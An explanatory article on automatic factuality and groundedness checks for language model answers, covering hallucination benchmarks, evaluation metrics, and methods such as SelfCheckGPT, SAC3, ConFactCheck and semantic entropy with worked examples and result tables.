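# Automatic Factuality Scores and Self-Checks on AI Answers Before Delivery

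## What a factuality check measures, and where it sits before delivery

A factuality check is an automatic test that a developer runs on a language model's draft answer before a user reads it. The test produces a score, usually between 0 and 1, for the whole answer or for each statement in it, and the software around the model uses that score to determine what happens to the draft. Some checks compare the draft with the same model's other answers to the question. Others break a long answer into short statements and look each one up. A few run inside the system that serves answers, where they must finish in the time a user is willing to wait. A check is useful only if its scores are close to what a careful person would conclude after looking up the facts, and if the operator uses them sensibly.

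### Why a fluent draft can be false

A language model writes by repeated prediction. It treats text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token that could come next, a probability given the tokens so far:

P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The formula does not include truth, though true sentences often get a high probability because the training text contains many of them. A false sentence in the same style can get one too. In *LAAF*, a review of who answers for the errors of language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) contrast this with a database, which returns nothing when no record matches. A language model still returns some text. They acknowledge that it may well hedge or decline, but its tone is not a reliable sign of whether anything supports the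 statement.

A formal result suggests that better training alone will not stop models from making false statements. If a model's probabilities match its training text, it must make false statements at some minimum rate, which depends on the share of facts that appear in that text only once. Developers can still train a model to say that it does not know, and leading models differ widely in how often they say so.

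Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a benchmark of hard factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original design: the model gets no documents and no search tool, and its instructions are to answer only if confident, since declining is better than a wrong answer. A second model then sorts each reply into correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The current version keeps these four grades, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

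i / (i + p + a)

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partial ones and a the number of questions not attempted. Correct answers do not enter at all. The rate is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right.

By this measure, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%, both at maximum reasoning effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The score also varies with reasoning effort. Carbon's 11% is for high effort, and Artificial Analysis lists it at 4% for medium effort, the same as Argon.

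The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly, and 11% of the remaining 42% is under 5% of all questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the announcement gives a net score of 48, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. Together with a rate of 50%, this implies about 65% correct and 17% incorrect. Opus therefore gets more questions right than Carbon but also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Leaving partial answers aside, about one in five of Opus's answers is false, against about one in fourteen of Carbon's. These figures show that a very capable model can still guess a lot, but they don't predict what users of a given product will see, because everyday questions are presumably easier and many products let the model search.

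Jackson and colleagues partly blame the way developers test models. When a benchmark counts only correct answers, a model can earn a point by guessing but not by answering "I don't know."

### True of the world, or supported by a document

Suppose a shop cut its returns period from 30 days to 14 but didn't update its returns page. A customer asks the shop's chatbot how long they have to return a kettle. The software fetches the page, and the chatbot answers 30 days, which matches the page but is false.

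An answer is factual if it is true, and grounded if a given document supports it, even if that document is wrong. The kettle answer is grounded but not factual. If the chatbot had answered "14 days", it would have been right, but a groundedness check against the same page would have marked the answer as an error. The two properties reliably match only when the document is correct and covers the question, and the check has no way to establish either condition, so both must be assumed.

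Much of the literature uses "hallucination" for both failures, meaning generated content that is false or unsupported. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), for example, applies the word to factual errors, logical contradictions and fabrications without a reliable basis. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), researchers first used the word for text that departs from a source, as in a bad summary, and later extended it to statements that are false about the world. A detection rate for "hallucinations" can therefore refer to either property, and finding out which requires checking how the study labelled its examples.

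Kim and colleagues want a narrower definition of hallucination that counts only confident errors. They audited 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined the term that way. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, though only four had done so in their own work. When the team re-ran existing detection methods, they found that the methods flagged replies that openly expressed doubt more often than confident errors. A check can therefore do well on a test set by catching errors like "I'm not sure, perhaps 1912", which already warn the reader, but do much worse when the same error is stated simply as "1912".

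### One answer on its way to the user

A longer draft answer to the kettle question might read, "You can return the kettle within 30 days. You need the receipt. We refund the card you paid with. Return postage is free."

The first step is to split the draft into units. A checker (any program that gives an answer or a statement a factuality or groundedness score) can take the answer whole, sentence by sentence, or as a list of claims, which are short statements that can each be checked separately. Here each sentence is one claim. Real answers pack several claims into a sentence, and a careless split can make them unclear. For example, if "it is free" is separated from the word "postage", a reader can't tell what is free.

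Next the pipeline gathers evidence. It already has the question, the draft and any documents the model drew on. It can also run the question through the model again or query a search engine, which takes more time and money. An operator that runs the model on its own machines may also be able to read the token probabilities and other internal values.

A benchmark has a reference answer for every question, but a pipeline checking a draft before delivery does not. If it had the correct answer, it could deliver that instead. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that in the current AA-Omniscience, the grading model compares each reply with a known correct answer. This is far easier than checking a draft without one, so the reliability of benchmark graders is poor evidence for the reliability of checks before delivery.

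Comparing several answers from the same model needs no documents, but Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that it cannot catch an error the model repeats consistently. Comparing an answer with documents can catch such an error if the documents contain the right information.

The pipeline then computes a score, which in the simplest scheme is the share of claims that the evidence supports. The returns page supports the first three sentences of the kettle answer but doesn't mention postage, so the score is 0.75. The pipeline compares this with a threshold, the score below which it stops delivering an answer unchanged. Chaturvedi and colleagues work through a medical case with the same score, in which a guideline supports three of four claims. Their threshold is 0.85, so the answer goes to a reviewer. They stress that no universal threshold exists. A developer has to set it using labelled examples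 from the deployment, weighing the harm of a false alarm there against the harm of a missed error.

An average of this kind can hide a serious error. An answer with twenty claims, one of them an invented drug dose, scores 0.95 and passes. A stricter design scores the whole answer by its worst claim, but it will stop many more long answers, since each extra claim is another chance of a false alarm.

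If the score falls below the threshold, the pipeline can send the draft back to the model for a rewrite, cut the doubtful claim, or flag the answer by warning the user or passing it to a human reviewer. It can also withhold the answer and tell the customer that the chatbot cannot help. Suppose it cuts the sentence about postage. The three remaining claims are all supported, so the answer gets a perfect score, but it still gives the customer the wrong deadline. If the shop does pay for return postage, the pipeline has also removed a true claim. Both errors can happen even when the check measures groundedness perfectly.

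### Entailment models and LLM judges

Most pipelines use one of two tools to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. One is an entailment model, or NLI (natural language inference) model, a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. If the first text is the returns page, which never mentions postage, the model should classify "return postage is free" as left open. The designer decides whether that counts as a failure. It plainly does for groundedness, but for factuality the page is hardly evidence either way.

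An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to rate or label an answer. It is more flexible because the prompt can supply documents, ask for reasons or define what counts as an error. Without documents, the judge relies on what it learned in training, which may include the mistake it is checking for. The judge also needs to be tested. Jackson and colleagues, for example, tried several models as graders for their benchmark and kept the one whose grades best matched human graders' grades.

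### How to read a checker's results

To test a checker, researchers need answers that people have already labelled true or false. If 50 of 1,000 answers are false, a checker that catches 80% of the false answers and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones will flag 40 false answers and 95 true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
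| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of false answers that the checker flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 40 of 135, or 30%. About seven flags in ten are therefore wrong, although the checker flags only one true answer in ten. The cause is the base rate. True answers outnumber false ones by 19 to 1, so the 10% of true answers that get flagged (95) outnumber the 80% of false answers that do (40). If half of the 1,000 answers were false, the same checker would flag 400 false answers and 50 true ones, a precision of 89%. Precision on a test set with many errors is therefore a poor guide to precision in a product whose answers are mostly true.

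Both numbers also depend on the threshold, so researchers often use a measure that does not, most commonly AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the checker scores a random false answer as riskier than a random true one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. If the checker in the table gives only a yes or a no, and ties count as half, its AUROC is 0.85. That figure is the same whether 5% or 50% of the answers are false, which makes it useful for comparing methods, but it is easily misread as the share of flagged answers that are false.

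The area under the precision-recall curve does depend on the base rate. It summarises a checker's precision at every level of recall as the threshold moves. Random guessing scores about the share of items in the target class. When the target is false answers, that is 0.05 in the table and 0.5 in a balanced test set. When the target is true answers, the table's figure is 0.95.

When people give grades instead of yes-or-no labels, studies tend to report a correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1. Pearson's version measures straight-line relations, and Spearman's compares only the rankings. A checker that scores every answer 0.2 too high can still correlate perfectly with human grades, but a threshold chosen on the human scale would then let bad answers through.

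Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, such as a checker and a person, after removing the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. In the table, the checker matches the human labels on 895 of 1,000 answers, so pₒ is 0.895. But pₑ is about 0.83, because both raters call most answers true, so kappa is only about 0.39. A program that never flagged anything would agree with the human labels 95% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

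Whether the checker in the table is good enough depends on what the operator does with flagged answers. If the operator withholds all of them, 40 users are spared a false answer, but 95 lose a true one. Of the 865 answers still delivered, 10 are false, which lowers the share of false answers from 5% to 1.2%. That may be worthwhile for questions about drug doses, but probably not for questions about kettles.

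A cheaper use of the same flags is to send the 135 flagged answers to a second, slower check. If that check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would also flag 32 of the 40 false answers and nine or ten of the 95 true ones. Precision would rise to about 77%, but recall would drop to 64% because the second check would let eight more false answers through. Unrelated mistakes are a strong assumption, though, because two checks that read the same outdated returns page will both pass its 30-day figure.

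## SelfCheckGPT: comparing an answer with fresh samples

An operator may have no document to check a draft against, for example when a user asks for a short biography of a footballer. The operator may also be unable to see the model's internal values, because many companies offer their models only through an interface that takes in a question and sends back text. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) proposed a check for this situation that asks the model the same question several more times and measures how far the new answers agree with the draft. Sampling checks for such models began with this paper, and later methods routinely use its check as their baseline.

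The idea follows from how a model picks its words. If the training text often gives the footballer's birth year, the model assigns that year a high probability, and nearly every sample will contain it. If the model never learned the year, it still has to put some number after "born in", and the probability spreads over many plausible ones. The draft might have 1980 and the samples 1978, 1983 and 1981. The check therefore assumes that samples will agree on facts the model has learned and differ on those it invents. It measures only agreement, so it indicates factuality only to the extent that this assumption holds.

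The samples need some randomness to be informative, and a setting called temperature controls how much they have. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens according to the model's probabilities. Manakul and colleagues produced each draft at temperature 0 and its samples at temperature 1.

### Five ways to compare a sentence with the samples

SelfCheckGPT has five versions, which differ in how they compare a sentence of the draft with the samples. In all of them, a higher score means a higher risk of error, the reverse of the support score in the kettle example.

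The first uses BERTScore, which measures how similar two sentences are by comparing a small language model's numerical representations of their words. In each sample, the program finds the sentence most similar to the draft's sentence. It then averages these similarities and subtracts the result from 1. This method may miss the contradiction between "born in 1980" and "born in 1978" because the sentences are very similar.

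The question-answering version compares content more directly. One model writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence, and another answers them twice, once from the draft and once from a sample. The score rises as more of the answers differ.

The n-gram version compares the draft with the samples without using a neural network. It counts how often each word, or short run of words, occurs in the samples and the draft, and turns the counts into probabilities. A sentence gets a high score if it contains a word that is rare in these texts, such as a birth year that no sample repeats. This method is crude, but it can still work on short answers. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) found a similar word-overlap baseline statistically tied with SelfCheckGPT's entailment version on trivia questions, though the two small models in that test answered only 5 to 12 of 200 questions correctly.

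In the entailment version, an entailment model reads a sample and then the draft's sentence r. It produces one raw number for "supports" (zₑ) and one for "contradicts" (z꜀), which the program converts into a probability:

P(contradict | r, sampleₙ) = exp(z꜀) / (exp(zₑ) + exp(z꜀))

The sentence's score is the average over N samples:

S(r) = (1/N) Σₙ P(contradict | r, sampleₙ)

The formula ignores the entailment model's third option, that the sample neither supports nor contradicts the sentence. Suppose a sample never mentions the birth year, and the model puts 90% on "neither", 8% on "contradicts" and 2% on "supports". The formula gives 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8, a high risk score based on almost no evidence. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, keeps all three options in its implementation, which would give 0.08 here. It also uses the highest sentence score as the score for the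 whole answer. Two studies that report results for "SelfCheckGPT-NLI" may therefore have used different calculations.

The last version replaces the entailment model with an LLM judge. The judge sees one sample and one sentence, and the prompt asks whether the sample supports the sentence, yes or no. The program converts each reply into a number xₙ, which is 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for anything else (N/A), and averages again:

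S(r) = (1/N) Σₙ xₙ

With five samples and the replies Yes, No, No, N/A and No, the score is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 0.7. An operator with a risk threshold of 0.5 would flag the sentence. Counting the unclear reply, N/A, as 0.5 is a choice. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025), a later method in the same family, drops such replies from the average, which would make the score 3/4, or 0.75.

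### The biography experiment

To test the five versions, Manakul and colleagues needed text with known errors. They picked 238 people whose biographies were among the longest fifth in a Wikipedia dataset and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model, write a Wikipedia-style passage about each. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand for factual accuracy. They marked 40% as majorly inaccurate, 33% as having minor inaccuracies and 27% as accurate. The team also drew 20 samples for each passage.

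On sentences that two annotators labelled, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.60 for the three classes and 0.75 when the two kinds of inaccuracy were combined. Evidently they agreed more easily on whether a sentence contained an error than on how bad it was.

The team scored the methods on single sentences by the area under the precision-recall curve, with inaccurate sentences as the target. For whole passages, they averaged the human labels (0 for accurate, 0.5 for minor inaccuracy, 1 for major inaccuracy) and correlated these averages with the checker's. GPT-3's interface also returned some token probabilities, so they could test a simpler method that scores a sentence by its least probable token.

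| Method | Area under the precision-recall curve | Pearson correlation, passages |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.730 | – |
| GPT-3's token probabilities | 0.875 | 0.58 |
| BERTScore | 0.820 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 0.843 | 0.61 |
| n-gram (single words) | 0.856 | 0.65 |
| Entailment | 0.925 | 0.74 |
| Prompt | 0.934 | 0.78 |

The prompt version performed best on both measures. Only the entailment and prompt versions clearly beat the token probabilities. The other three did worse than the probabilities on single sentences but matched or beat them on passages. So the gain depended on both the samples and a good method of comparing the answer with them.

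The name "SelfCheck" is not quite accurate here, because in the prompt version GPT-3.5 judged answers written by GPT-3. When Sawczyn and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, as the judge instead, the area under the curve rose only from 0.934 to 0.936. A longer prompt with examples didn't help either (0.934).

The method doesn't need 20 samples. With four, the prompt version's passage correlation was still 0.76. Sawczyn and colleagues also found steep gains on these biographies up to about five samples and small ones after that. Using fewer samples reduces the number of judge calls, since the prompt version makes one for every pair of sentence and sample. A passage of eight sentences takes 160 judge calls with 20 samples but 32 with four, plus the calls that produce the samples.

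Manakul and colleagues also gave the judge a real Wikipedia passage about the person in place of the samples, and the correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.86. That difference is a rough measure of how much the method loses by having no reference, so an operator that has a good document should use it. The remaining gap between 0.86 and 1 must have other causes, presumably the judge's mistakes, facts missing from the reference passage and disagreements among the annotators.

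### One old model, one genre and very many errors

All these results come from one model, now several years old, writing one kind of text. The more serious limit is that 73% of the sentences were inaccurate. A program that flags every sentence would already have a precision of 73%, and few operators would deploy a model that is wrong so often.

Counts from Sawczyn and colleagues show that the high scores can conceal many false alarms. They broke the same biographies into 5,488 facts, each a triple such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure), and had GPT-4o label each fact by whether the person's Wikipedia biography supported it. The labels therefore measure groundedness, since a true fact missing from Wikipedia counts as an error. They gave each fact the average SelfCheckGPT score of the sentences that contain it. The prompt version flagged 95% of the unsupported facts but also 68% of the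 supported ones, so an operator that cut everything it flagged would lose most of the supported facts. The comparison puts SelfCheckGPT at a disadvantage, because it scores whole sentences and can't tell a true fact from a false one in the same sentence.

One version of FactSelfCheck did better by having the judge compare each fact, instead of each sentence, with the samples. It also caught 95% of the unsupported facts, and it flagged fewer of the supported ones, though still 47%. When Sawczyn and colleagues asked GPT-4o to correct the biographies from memory, 31% of the resulting sentences were factual if it had the list of doubtful facts, compared with 25% if it had a list of doubtful sentences and 23% if it had neither.

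The finer check costs more. An average biography contains about 26 facts, so this version needs roughly 530 calls with 20 samples, against 160 for SelfCheckGPT. A cheaper version extracts a list of facts from every sample once and then counts in how many lists each fact appears:

H(f) = 1 − (number of samples containing f) / N

That takes about 30 calls, but on the biographies its sentence-level area is lower, at 0.885.

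To see whether SelfCheckGPT works beyond biographies, Sawczyn and colleagues built a second dataset from 460 passages that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had written on many subjects. Human annotators had found errors in 21.7% of its 5,660 sentences, a share much closer to what an operator might face. The area under the precision-recall curve fell to 0.469 for the prompt version and 0.326 for the entailment version, where chance would give 0.217.

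Part of this drop comes from the lower chance level here. But the prompt version covered about three quarters of the distance between chance and a perfect score on the biographies, and only about a third here. The low-compute counting version of FactSelfCheck did slightly better than either, at 0.485. A flaw in the test may have lowered the scores of all the methods. OpenAI had withdrawn the exact version of GPT-3.5 that generated some of the passages, so the samples for those came from a successor, which may store different facts.

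Extra samples did not help on this dataset. The area under the curve for inaccurate sentences fell as the number of samples rose from 1 to 20. Sawczyn and colleagues suspect that the measure is more to blame than the method, because a checker that gives every sentence the same score can still get a high area, and scores from one or two samples are nearly that coarse. Either way, the finding that four or five samples are enough is based on the biographies.

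### Asking the question in other words

Samples can also agree on a false answer. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) report that ChatGPT gave the wrong answer every time it was asked whether pi is smaller than 3.2. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer that recurs in every sample a self-consistent error. Comparing the samples cannot reveal such an error. Zhang and colleagues also found the opposite case, in which ChatGPT answered a question about a US senator correctly at temperature 0 but incorrectly in samples at a higher temperature. A sampling check would have flagged the correct answer.

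Their remedy is to reword the question as well as resample the answer. In their main example, the model is asked "Is 3691 a prime number?" It says no, claiming that 7 and 13 divide it, and says no again when the question is repeated. But it correctly says that 3691 is prime when asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" and when asked whether the number's only factors are itself and one.

SAC3 first asks a model for ten rephrasings of the user's question and discards any that change its meaning. It then puts each of the k remaining questions to the model that wrote the draft. Finally, an LLM judge compares each new question and answer with the original pair. It has to read the questions too, because "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "yes" to "Does 3691 have other divisors?" The score is the share of pairs that disagree:

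Z = (1/k) Σⱼ C(original pair, pairⱼ)

where C is 0 if the two pairs mean the same and 1 if they don't. An operator can also put the questions to a second model and add its disagreements to the score, with a weight that reflects how far it trusts that model.

The improvement looks large on yes-or-no questions. Zhang and colleagues used 500 questions about prime numbers and 500 about whether a state ever had a senator from a given college. With GPT-3.5, repeating the original question gave an AUROC of 0.659 on the prime number questions and 0.561 on the senator questions, while rephrasing it gave 0.994 and 0.997.

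These figures are somewhat suspect. The team wrote the test answers themselves, and every number in the set is prime, so the correct answer is always "yes". A model that called every number prime as soon as the wording changed would get a perfect score. The senator questions have the same weakness because the correct answer is always "no".

In the more realistic test, GPT-3.5 answered two sets of 250 open questions, and the team labelled its answers by hand. Rephrasing raised the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.813 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and from 0.705 to 0.772 on Natural Questions, which come from real searches. These gains of about 0.07 are useful, but they leave detection well short of near-perfect.

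Adding a second model, Guanaco-33B, further improved results on HotpotQA (to 0.870) but not on Natural Questions. On a set of senator questions where every test answer was false, it reduced the share of false answers caught from 97% to 86%, because the second model refused to answer many of the questions. A second model is useful only if it can answer questions on the subject. Most of the benefit of rephrasing came from the first five versions of a question, and Zhang and colleagues recommend two to four in practice.

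### Checking only the key facts

SAC3 still compares whole answers. Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, published in November 2025, instead ask the model only about the details that are most likely to be wrong. Their method, ConFactCheck, works through a draft such as "Argentina won the World Cup in the years 1978, 1986 and 2006" in four steps:

1. A language-processing tool picks out the names, dates and numbers, here Argentina, the World Cup and the three years.
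2. A small model writes a question for each one, such as when Argentina won the World Cup.
3. The language model answers each question without seeing the draft. Here it might give 1978, 1986 and 2022.
4. An LLM judge compares each answer with the draft, and marks the years as a mismatch.

Facts that match go through a second stage, which uses the probabilities of the five most likely tokens in the model's answer. If a statistical test can't distinguish these probabilities from an even spread, the answer was probably a guess, and ConFactCheck flags the fact despite the match. A sentence's score is the share of its facts that are flagged.

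Gupta and colleagues compared the method with its predecessors on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each cell below lists the Llama result first, then the Qwen result. The first four rows show areas under the precision-recall curve, and the last shows the average time per question on Natural Questions.

| Test | SelfCheckGPT, prompt | SAC3, rephrasing only | ConFactCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
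| Natural Questions | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.59 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.80 |
| HotpotQA | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| WebQA | 0.54 / 0.68 | 0.63 / 0.55 | 0.66 / 0.71 |
| Biographies | 0.92 / 0.90 | – | 0.86 / 0.85 |
| Seconds | 13.4 / 12.2 | 15.5 / 29.4 | 9.5 / 9.0 |

ConFactCheck beats SelfCheckGPT in three of the eight comparisons, ties in one and loses in four, including both comparisons on the biographies. SAC3 does poorly and is the slowest of the three, though Gupta and colleagues ran it with only a few rephrasings.

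The case for ConFactCheck is therefore mainly its speed, but that advantage depends on how many samples SelfCheckGPT uses. ConFactCheck needs 3.8 calls per question on average, while SelfCheckGPT used 20 samples in this comparison. When Gupta and colleagues reran SelfCheckGPT on WebQA with five samples, its score did not change, and it took 8.4 seconds against ConFactCheck's 8.8. ConFactCheck was still more accurate on that dataset.

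Unlike SelfCheckGPT, the second stage also needs token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces withhold. Without that stage, ConFactCheck's area with Llama falls from 0.73 to 0.66 on Natural Questions and from 0.66 to 0.56 on WebQA. When token probabilities are unavailable, Gupta and colleagues suggest running the check on an open model, even if a closed one wrote the answer.

The choice of key facts also doesn't seem to matter much. When the questions targeted random words from the sentence instead of names and dates, the area changed by at most 0.02 on every question set, and on one it increased. The benefit apparently comes from asking narrow questions about the draft, whichever words they target.

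The areas in the table are hard to judge in absolute terms because chance depends on how often each model was wrong. Gupta and colleagues give those rates for another family of models, Microsoft's Phi-3. The smallest Phi-3 model got 65% of Natural Questions wrong, so chance is about 0.65, and ConFactCheck reached 0.69. Across three model sizes and three datasets, ConFactCheck scored 0.04 to 0.17 above chance.

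The labels may slightly understate the method's accuracy. One HotpotQA question asks which White House office building was once the State, War, and Navy Building. A model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it dates from 1952, when construction ran from 1871 to 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the paragraph because of the date. The dataset's label covers only the building's name, so the flag counted as a false alarm.

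## Semantic entropy: grouping sampled answers by meaning

SelfCheckGPT takes each sentence of the draft and asks whether the samples support it. Another way to use samples is to ignore the draft and measure how widely they spread. If ten answers to "What is the capital of France?" name ten cities, the model is guessing, whichever city the draft happens to name. The standard measure of spread is entropy:

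H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the possible answers, and p is the probability of each. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more answers.

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, but one answer can be worded in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with a model that says "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats. If "Rome" is replaced with "It's Paris", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, although the model now puts 90% of its probability on the same city. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before calculating the entropy gives 0.33. Kuhn and colleagues call this entropy over meanings semantic entropy.

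### From samples to a score

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues refined the method and tested it much more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). Both versions sample answers, group them by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups.

In the *Nature* version, the program draws ten answers at temperature 1 and one at temperature 0.1, which stands for the answer a user would get. Kuhn and colleagues had found a temperature of 0.5 best, because higher temperatures make the samples more varied but less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues report that sampling details matter little, though they must matter at the extremes. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which a very small model answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of zero, yet five samples were D, A, B, D and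 C, an entropy of 1.92 bits (1.33 nats). Five draws from the same probabilities would almost certainly all have been D, so the two figures presumably come from different sampling settings.

Two answers go in the same group if an entailment model finds that each entails the other. Both directions are needed because "it launched on 1 October 1998" entails "it launched in 1998", but not the reverse. The program attaches the question to both answers because an answer like "Paris" is not a full statement on its own. It compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Ten answers need nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ.

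Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand, their entailment model judged sameness of meaning correctly in 92.7% of cases on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for this job in their main experiments because its decisions agreed well with human raters. A correct decision can still lead to a false alarm. For example, one model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it gave the year in one sample and the full date in two others. The program put the year and the full date in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer.

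The last step adds up the probabilities within each group c and takes the entropy, where x is the question and s an answer:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), over all s in c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x)

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is tiny for long answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the tokens' log probabilities, though they admit that this correction has little theoretical justification. They also rescale the group probabilities so that they add up to 1. The 2023 paper estimated semantic entropy differently, by averaging −log P(c | x) with equal weight for every group. For groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, that estimate is 1.20 nats, while the formula above gives 0.33, so a threshold set for one version won't work for the other.

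For interfaces that withhold token probabilities, Farquhar and colleagues offer a "discrete" version that only counts samples, so that P(c | x) is the number of answers in the group divided by the number drawn. It performed about as well. If ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the score is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

The highest possible score for ten samples is ln 10, or 2.30, when every answer means something different. The score is 0 when all ten mean the same thing, whether they are right or repeat the same mistake.

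The score also applies to the question as a whole, so it doesn't distinguish one draft answer from another. With groups of 6, 3 and 1, a draft that agrees with the group of six and a draft that agrees with the outlier both get 0.90, though the outlier is probably the worse answer. To catch outliers, an operator also has to compare the draft with the groups.

### Tests on short answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models from Meta, with about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. They counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. With the largest model, the AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model reads a passage first. On TriviaQA, ten samples formed 3.9 groups on average when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Simply counting the groups gave an AUROC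 of 0.79 on TriviaQA, but only 0.66 on CoQA.

The *Nature* experiments covered six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Farquhar and colleagues gave each model 400 test questions from each of five datasets: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. The models answered in one sentence. Some datasets come with passages that contain the answers, but the team withheld these because the models would have made too few errors to study with them.

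They compared semantic entropy with three other methods. The first is plain entropy over wordings. The second, P(True), prompts the model to say whether its main answer is true, given its own sampled answers and up to 20 labelled examples. The third is a classifier trained on labelled answers to predict errors from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes internally at each token. The AUROCs below are averages over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

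| Method | Needs labelled answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.790 |
| P(True) | a few, in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | no | 0.691 |
| Classifier on hidden states | yes, for training | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC was stable across model families and sizes, at 0.78 to 0.81. This was 0.1 higher than the AUROC of entropy computed on wordings, which is good evidence that grouping answers by meaning helps, because the two methods otherwise use the same samples. The lead over P(True) may be less likely to last, because P(True) improved with model size. Farquhar and colleagues expect it might become more competitive for very capable models. The largest model they tested on these questions was Llama 2 70B, which is far weaker than today's largest models.

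The labels measure factuality to the extent that the datasets' reference answers are true. Given the question, GPT-4 labelled each model answer by whether it meant the same as the reference answer. The team checked these labels against human judgement and kept GPT-4 because it did better than the other automatic graders they tried.

They also simulated withholding answers to the questions with the highest entropy, which should raise accuracy on the rest. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, accuracy rose more with semantic entropy than with any of the alternatives.

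### Turning the claims of a biography into questions

A paragraph makes many claims, and two good paragraphs about the same person may make different ones. One sample may describe her family and another her profession. Grouping whole paragraphs by meaning would put nearly every sample in its own group, even if the model knew all the facts.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore have a model split the biography into claims and, for each one, write six questions that the claim might answer, without giving away its specifics. The original model answers each question three times in a few words, producing 18 short answers per claim. For each question, the program computes the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, then averages the results over the six questions.

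Suppose the claim is that a footballer was born in 1980, and the new answers are 1980, 1980 and 1978. Counting the original claim, the groups have sizes 3 and 1, and the entropy is 0.56 nats. If all three new answers are 1978, the group sizes and entropy are the same, although every new answer now contradicts the claim. SelfCheckGPT's prompt version would score the two cases 0.33 and 1. Averaging over six questions may not fix this, since a model that consistently answers 1978 would contradict the claim each time.

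The method still outperformed the alternatives on the team's own test. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and the team labelled the resulting 150 claims by hand, finding 45 false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true. The claims that remained were also most accurate with semantic entropy when only a few were rejected, but P(True) did slightly better when about 20% were rejected. With 45 false claims from a single model, small differences like this one mean little. Farquhar and colleagues say the main source of errors was the question-writing step, because some questions missed the point of the claim.

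### Confabulations and learned errors

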